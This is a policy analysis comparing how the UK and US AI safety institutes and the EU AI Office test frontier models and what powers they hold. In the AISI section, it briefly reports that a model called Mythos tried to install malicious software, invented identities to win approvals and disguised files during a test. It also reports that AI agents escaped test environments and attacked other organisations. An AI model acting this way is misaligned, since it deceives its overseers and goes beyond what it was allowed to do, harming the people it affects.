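# Advisory and binding powers of government AI safety bodies: the UK and US institutes and the EU AI Office

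## The expert bodies compared, and what advising and deciding mean

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations whose technical staff examine the most capable AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and judge what harm those models could do. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the European Union's AI Office. Governments set them up because ministers and officials lack the knowledge to judge a new model on their own. A government can ask experts for advice and make the decision itself, or it can let the experts decide. Neither option is obviously right, since experts on AI risk disagree with one another and may have leanings that the public does not share. Britain and the United States have chosen to take advice and keep the decisions. The EU has given its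 experts' work legal force, though the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the formal decisions.

### How the three bodies came about

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is a research body inside a government department, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), who admire the institute, credit it in their opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models that companies had not yet released. They also count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

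The American body dates from the same month. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the old institute had aimed to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks, while the new centre would concentrate on American competitiveness and threats from foreign systems. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric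 reported in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The American centre was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. The order defined the new term as the same technologies that federal law already covers as AI, TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By October the centre was called CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has much the same list of tasks as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

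The European Commission founded the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, the law the office was to help enforce. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the legal guide artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but did not change the dates for models. The AI Office therefore had no power to compel a model developer to do anything for nearly two and a half years, and its position during that time was closer to AISI's than to a regulator's.

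### What the developers know and governments do not

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters, translating and repairing computer code, and companies can build it into many products, including customer-service tools under their own brands. The term comes from EU law. The definition in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act requires "significant generality", however the maker markets the model, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The act sets different rules for models and for AI systems, which are the products people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on a general-purpose model. This distinction affects the AI Office's powers.

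In a pre-deployment evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test a model before its release. They measure what it can do and try to defeat its safeguards against harm. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and AISI has also built its work around access to models before release.

DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, is an example of the tools testers use before or after a model's release. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it in partnership with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as chemical synthesis, where the same method can yield a useful or a dangerous substance. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that Scale ran about 30 models through the test. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. Even when a model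 recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. These figures are useful, but they don't determine what the policy should be. Someone still has to weigh the help a model gives honest chemists against the help it gives a poisoner, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must make that decision.

Developers begin with far more knowledge of a model than any outside tester. They choose the training data, see the model at every stage of training, run their own tests, design the safeguards and then watch what customers do. Outsiders usually get access late and for a short time. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists what the Commission may now demand from a provider, all of which a government would otherwise lack: technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on the model and,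 if those do not suffice, access to the model itself, including its source code. Christoph argues that without reliable information of this kind, the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its obligations. Fenkell noted that models learn from even good tests once they circulate widely, so evaluators need questions that no model has seen.

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they do not know everything. If AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, the companies had presumably missed some of them or not judged them serious, so outside experts can add to what is known. But a minister who reads the experts' report still knows less than they do. A legal right to demand documents narrows the gap in knowledge between developers and the government's experts, but it does not help a minister understand those experts. This second gap raises the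 choice between asking experts for advice and delegating decisions to them.

### Advising, ordering and really deciding

Advisory power is the ability to test, report and recommend while someone else decides. A house surveyor can report that the roof will fail within five years, but the buyer can still buy the house. Binding power is the legal ability to impose duties, order action or punish refusal. A food inspector with the power to shut a restaurant's kitchen can do so even if the owner disagrees, though the owner can appeal.

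For AI, "advising" and "deciding" can describe an expert body's relation to companies or to its own government. A body has power over companies if it can require them to provide access to a model or make changes to it. Within government, its judgement may be final, or it may go to an official who makes the decision. A body could have strong powers over companies and still need a politician's permission to use them.

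Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. For example, the owner of a small firm has formal authority over its annual accounts because she signs them. But if she signs whatever her accountant gives her because she could not find an error in it anyway, he has most of the real authority. Real authority tends to follow knowledge, so a body with no legal power can gain it if the people with formal authority usually accept its judgment.

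In economic models of advice, the principal is whoever holds the right to decide, and she may either ask an expert for advice or let the expert decide. The expert's bias is the gap between the decision he prefers and the one the principal would want if she knew everything he knows. For example, a car owner with full knowledge of her brakes would replace the pads when 3 millimetres remain. Her mechanic, who earns money on the job, would replace them at 4, so his bias is one millimetre. She can let him decide and pay for new pads a little early, or decide herself based on his report of the wear, which he has a reason to exaggerate.

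An honest mechanic who is more cautious than his customer is biased in this sense, so calling an expert biased is not a criticism. Two experts who want the same thing can still read the same evidence differently, but the definition of bias excludes such disagreements by assuming that the principal and the expert know the same facts.

An expert body's instructions or circumstances may bias it, whatever the personal views of its staff. Besides testing, CAISI must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The AI Office must help enforce the AI Act and also support the competitiveness of the EU economy. AISI depends on the companies it tests for access. Each of these arrangements could bias a body's judgement, though none of them proves that it has.

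### The powers side by side

The British column below is based on Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the American one on NIST, and the European one on Christoph and the legal texts. For the AI Office, "may order" and "penalties" apply to providers of general-purpose models.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statutory powers over developers; a research body inside a government department | Executive action; a centre within NIST | Commission decision of January 2024 and the AI Act |
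| Route to model access | Goodwill of the developers | Voluntary agreements with developers; anyone can download open-weight models | Formal demands for information and for access to the model, with fines for refusal |
| What it may publish | Research, test findings and its testing software | Assessments of named models, guidelines and best practices | Guidance on the act; for certain AI systems it must publish its decisions |
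| What it may order | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance, measures to reduce risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who takes the final decision | The developer on release; ministers and Parliament on policy | The developer on release; the administration and Congress on policy | The European Commission |

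The three bodies differ least in the publication row. All three can publish, and for AISI and CAISI publishing is the main way to reach anyone outside government. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and test without permission. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Such tools can spread one body's methods to others that never agreed to follow its advice.

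### Why the AI Office is not an independent agency

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, although it is commonly pictured as an independent expert agency that regulates AI companies. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the supervision of AI, and every reference to the office in the act counts as a reference to the Commission. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside an ordinary Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The office follows the Commission's internal processes, and its officials either already worked on AI in the department or were moved from other work. A footnote states that it is not a "European Office"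 as defined in the EU's financial rules, despite its full name.

*Article 88*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the rules for model providers, but requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Under its founding decision, the office investigates possible infringements, conducts evaluations and assists "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Its specialists gather evidence and draft decisions, and the Commission issues the demands, orders and fines in its own name.

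Formally, all three bodies advise. AISI and CAISI advise governments that rely on agreement to get models tested, while the AI Office works for the European Commission, which can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The AI Office's experts may still have no more legal control over the outcome than AISI's, since neither Article 3 nor the founding decision obliges the commissioners to accept their conclusions. Their actual authority depends on how often their superiors send drafts back, and outsiders have had little chance to learn how often that happens because the enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

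A decision of the AI Office under the articles added in July 2026 is still, in law, a decision of the Commission, although the wording of those articles, read alone, can suggest that the Office has powers of its own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put the AI Office in charge of certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems the regulation provides for on-site inspections, orders, fines and daily penalty payments, and its wording throughout is that "the AI Office" may inspect or shall adopt a decision. The Office's legal status is the same as before because the regulation left its definition in Article 3 unchanged, while amending others there, such as that of a safety component.

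## The case for testing by agreement: the UK and US institutes

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a company hand over a model, yet leading American developers have let both bodies test models before release. Defenders of this arrangement see the lack of legal power as an advantage. They argue that companies are more open with a tester that cannot punish them, so a government learns more by asking for cooperation than by ordering it. Critics answer that a company can stop being open as soon as openness harms its interests.

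### How a voluntary test works

Testing begins with an agreement between the government and the developer. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for the public to learn about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Britain has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has claimed that Britain is the only country outside the United States that can examine almost every frontier model from the big Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

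With black-box access, testers put questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer would. With white-box access they can study its internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommended these terms in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* so that developers, evaluators and policymakers would know what to expect of one another. AISI's researchers see more than a customer does because they remove many of the restrictions on the public version of a model. No British law sets a minimum testing period, so the time available depends on the company. The American scheme of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days.

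AISI tests how well models can carry out cyber-attacks, help with dangerous biology and chemistry, act without supervision and influence people. It also tests whether their safeguards hold. In the summer of 2026 its researchers gave a demanding task to Anthropic's Mythos model. Without being told to, Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, Eastern Eye reported in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

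The institute then tells the company what it found. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The public learns much less. AISI published its first overview of trends in December 2025, after two years of testing and more than 30 models. It aggregated the results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so they show where the industry is heading but give little help in judging one company's model. AISI sometimes publishes findings about a named model, as in April 2026, when it reported that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. CAISI used to publish assessments of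 particular models too, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

When AISI and a developer disagree about a risk, AISI can advise the company to reduce it but can do nothing further if the company declines, as Ritchie points out in the August 2026 commentary *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

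### The statute Britain promised

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out AISI's mission to build what the state would need to understand the risks of advanced AI and make governance possible. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name better reflected its concern with weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute still describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe".

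In January 2025 the government had agreed, in reply to a committee of MPs, that AI needed its own legislation. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and would put AISI on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute would have made the institute harder for a later government to abolish. It would not necessarily have let the institute demand a model from a developer, a power that would have had to come from the binding rules.

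Ministers delivered neither. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not say yes or no, but said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a web page that republishes parliamentary records. In October Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question about binding functions by describing the institute's research and repeating the point about existing regulators. In December an MP called the absence of an AI bill from that session "profoundly disappointing" and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI.

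In the next session, in May 2026, the government announced a different bill, on "regulating for growth", with powers to create sandboxes in which businesses can try out new products under controlled conditions. A minister defended this approach in the House of Lords on 4 June and repeated that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

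"Point of use" means that a bank's regulator supervises the bank's lending software and a medical regulator supervises a diagnostic tool. This works well for most products but badly for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because no regulator licenses the use of a chatbot for that purpose. Ministers said that "most" AI should fall under this approach, and the January 2025 promise concerned the remainder.

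### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that he had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

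They had to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has crossed it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. The public may get the model later still.

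The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security are responsible for the scheme. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISSI, then called CAISI. Trump added in section 3(c) that nothing in the section should be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

That wording limits only its own section. Ten days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, and the company and the government disagreed about an apparent flaw that might let adversaries get round its safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice,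 so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 1 July, by which time users in allied countries had gone without the models for more than two weeks, according to a University of Surrey paper.

The US government can therefore act when a developer disagrees with its testers, but the measure is severe and comes from another area of law. A voluntary tester can send a private warning, and the Commerce Department can cut off a model's foreign users. The order of June 2026 created no intermediate measure, such as a duty to repair a particular fault before release. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how this episode might affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer might reasonably fear that if it reveals a fault to one part of government, another part that can shut down its product will learn of it.

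The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it confidential. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official said only that it provided for cybersecurity tests and that the labs were free to decline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework, but by early December there was no sign that it had done so. Trump and six companies also agreed a voluntary White House accord in September, under which the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

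### What candour costs

A tester without legal powers depends on what developers choose to share. Defenders of AISI think this helps it. They expect that a company facing a possible fine will send lawyer-checked documents and answer only the questions it must, while a company that expects help with a fault may show an unfinished model and explain what worries its own engineers. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should not become a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank still wanted a narrow law on frontier AI, enforced by someone other than AISI.

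Developers have praised the arrangement too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had submitted its Astra model to the American review and called the process "productive". OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

This account of how engineers behave is believable, and AISI's record of faults found and repaired supports it. But the record can't show that a regulator would have found fewer faults, because the AI Office's enforcement powers are too new for a comparison.

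The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that no company has to share anything. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. A company with a dangerous model and a tight launch schedule has the most reason to skip a test. Publicity could help, because a company known to have refused would have to explain itself to customers and journalists. But the American scheme doesn't require the government or the companies to publish the results or even disclose who took part, CBS News found. Altman chose to mention Astra's review, but a company that avoided one could keep quiet.

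Two members of Congress want to make the June order's voluntary 30-day reviews compulsory. On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk reported that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

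Candour also limits what the public learns, because the testers promise discretion in return. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. In private they talk about their worries over new systems, and many want more government intervention, according to an opinion column in Mint, *The UK has already built the watchdog*. Even Parliament has had difficulty reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director in September that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The delay may only reflect a full diary, but it would be odd for a public watchdog to be less accessible to Parliament than to the companies it tests.

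Critics go further and suspect that a tester will hesitate to criticise companies that can withdraw its access. This is difficult to prove because outsiders cannot see criticism that was never written. AISI's report on Mythos is evidence against the suspicion, but perhaps only weak evidence, because Anthropic had itself restricted the model at first over its ability to carry out cyber-attacks, and a public finding that Mythos was dangerous matched the company's own position. Stronger evidence would be a report, published shortly before a launch, that named a company and found its safeguards weak after the company had called them strong. Such a report is unlikely because AISI shares faults privately and publishes trends in aggregate.

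### Tests that change faster than law

A legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, while AI developers release new models every few months. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press an example of how quickly a test can become outdated. Evaluators used to check whether a model had reached the right final answer, such as a correctly booked flight. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions, might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators now have to inspect every step. A statute that had fixed the older method would require companies to pass a test that misses such mistakes.

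Laws can also be incomplete from the start. In the parliamentary debate of December 2025, an MP recalled that the Online Safety Act 2023 had left out deepfake pornography, which Parliament was only then addressing in another bill. The MP wanted faster legislation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025), but a defender of voluntary testing could use the same example to argue that legislators are poor at predicting which harms will matter.

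The flexibility argument is right about the content of tests, but it does not settle whether access should be voluntary. A law can require a company to provide its model for examination and leave the examination to experts. The Tony Blair Institute proposed this when it said that Parliament should mostly delegate thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to competent authorities rather than set them in primary legislation. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill leaves the details to Commerce Department regulations, written in coordination with the NSA and others.

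Flexible standards are harder to check, especially when they are secret. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing test questions spoils them and publishing a threshold for cyber-attacks might help attackers as well as developers. But the American scheme conceals much more than its test questions. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It also objects that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without them, a hospital group or bank that is refused early access cannot know why.

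Liu's remedies would keep the scheme voluntary. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the standards. These are research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Liu accepts that an additional assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

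Her proposal would do more to stop the NSA from assessing its own work than to reduce secrecy. The centres would be independent of the developers, but they would work for the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They could find a badly designed benchmark, but they would be less able to tell the public that the government had set its threshold too high for political reasons. The public would still not see the standard.

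### Evidence before rules

The British government founded AISI in the belief that it had to understand AI before it could regulate it well. Rules written in ignorance might burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and only governments could test for some national security dangers, because those tests require secret knowledge. In October 2026, Narayan made a version of this argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that new laws are not enough without institutions that have the expertise to act.

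The comparison with the factory inspectors of 1833 works well for expertise but poorly for voluntary testing, because the inspectors had legal powers, including the right to enter a factory without the owner's consent. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no right of entry.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has criticised the evidence-first position on two grounds. In *Safety first?* (2024), it argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. Testing a general model in a laboratory does not reveal how it will behave in a particular hospital or school, so it called for evaluations in context, carried out with each sector's regulators. It also wanted new statutory powers to replace voluntary access, because without a law, a test result does not oblige anyone to act. Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute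 said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that evaluations need "comprehensive legislation and robust enforcement" to support them.

The institute made its criticism more specific in July 2026. It credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, but said that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation and was cut off from any regulator that could act on its findings. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appeared. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted someone other than AISI to regulate, so the two think tanks disagreed less than their language about trust and enforcement suggests.

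Evidence first is a reasonable policy for a new institute, but it needs some account of when there is enough evidence, which British ministers have not given. In January 2025 they accepted the need for binding rules. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations, Narayan said only that he would look at regulation if it became the right way to protect the public, ITPro reported in *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He did not say on either occasion what AISI would have to find to make legislation necessary, so ministers are not committed to acting on any test result.

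The American administration's position is different and in one respect more consistent. Trump's order opposes "overly burdensome regulation" in principle, on the ground that it would hold back an industry on which American security and prosperity depend. On this view, the tests are meant to help the government strengthen its own networks and those of hospitals and banks before attackers get similar tools, rather than to prepare for regulation. A few weeks of early access helps even if nobody can stop a release, because defenders gain time to repair their software. But this protects only against models whose developers take part, and it does little about dangers other than cyberattacks, since the June order concerns cyber capabilities.

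### What a country without frontier developers gains

Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it, and the other leading Western developers are also American. If Britain ordered a company to change a model, the company might withhold it from Britain, leaving the country less informed and no safer. Companies may, however, invite in a British tester whose work helps them. A minister pointed to such access in June 2026, telling the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that examined both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

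AISI's usefulness also gives Britain influence with other governments. In April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos, and that Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Australia has set up an institute on the British model. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies, and had the institute publish a letter about the growing risks. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

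Britain's bargaining position is weaker than the list of invitations suggests. The companies value the skill Britain can contribute, but they and Washington can do without it. AISI's early access to Fable did not protect British customers when Lutnick cut them off in June. In November 2026, after a loss of access that September, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI's whole model of working before release had been under threat. The University of Surrey's paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might protect a supply of models from sudden American decisions, but the government that gave it could still change its mind.

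Britain's lack of legal power is also partly a choice. Companies that sell to British banks, hospitals and government departments have reason to obey British law, even if the British market is much smaller than the American one. The government does not know how much they would accept, because it has not proposed a duty to provide models for testing. In his October speech, Narayan instead urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, Eastern Eye reported in *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. He left developers to judge whether their control was adequate.

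## The case for binding powers: the EU AI Office

In the EU, as in Britain, a developer is the first to judge whether its model is safe. But the European Commission can demand the evidence behind that judgement, have experts test the model, require changes and fine a company that refuses. The AI Office does most of this work on the Commission's behalf. Supporters of these powers say that a company should not be able to stop cooperating when the results become awkward. Sceptics doubt that a law can keep up with the models, or that officials will dare to make decisions they may have to defend in court.

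### Which models count as a systemic risk

The heaviest duties in the AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*. It may have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A computer performing a billion billion of them every second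 would need nearly four months to reach the threshold.

A developer can work out this figure before the model exists. Large training runs take a lot of planning, and developers reserve the computers in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains (recitals are the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law). The European Commission's text of *Article 52* therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. If a provider fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

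To argue that its model is an exception, the provider has to show that the model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under Article 52, the provider presents its arguments with its notification, which may be due before anyone can test the finished model. A company that notifies early can argue only from plans, forecasts and smaller trial versions. If the arguments lack enough support, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The company has two weeks to notify, but the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

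The Commission can also designate a model that no presumption covers, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the act, include the quality or size of the training data. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* says that the Commission should weigh the criteria together. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission has said that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. It might therefore designate a model that can run programs and send emails but not a similar one that only answers questions.

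A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

At this stage doubt counts against the company, so the presumption stands if experts can't agree whether a model trained above the threshold is dangerous. The Commission bears more of the burden of proof at later stages, when it wants a company to change or withdraw a model.

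### What the provider must do

Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the amended act, sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give the AI Office this documentation on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model the information those companies need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

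Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies;
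- protect the model, and the computers and buildings that house it, against cyber-attacks.

These are broad instructions. The article sets no minimum number of tests or acceptable level of risk, so a provider could spend heavily and still not know whether it had complied. The voluntary Code of Practice fills some of the gap by setting out in detail how a provider can meet its duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers matters such as a model's ability to act on its own. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification. A provider that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers its duties.

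Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still fulfil its duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories can rely on a method the authorities have already accepted. Signing can also help a company later, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

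### From conversation to recall

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, in which its staff discuss how a company assesses and reduces risks. The Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and has said that they would continue after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It may use those powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

The mildest formal step is a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. The AI Office can choose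 to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and may request access to the model through an API (the connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*.

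Neither Article 92 nor Article 93 requires a provider to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The summary of *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention release. The Commission may know about a model early because of the notification, but the provider can still put it on the market without asking permission. On this point the EU's law is milder than the American bill of November 2026, which would make developers wait for a government review.

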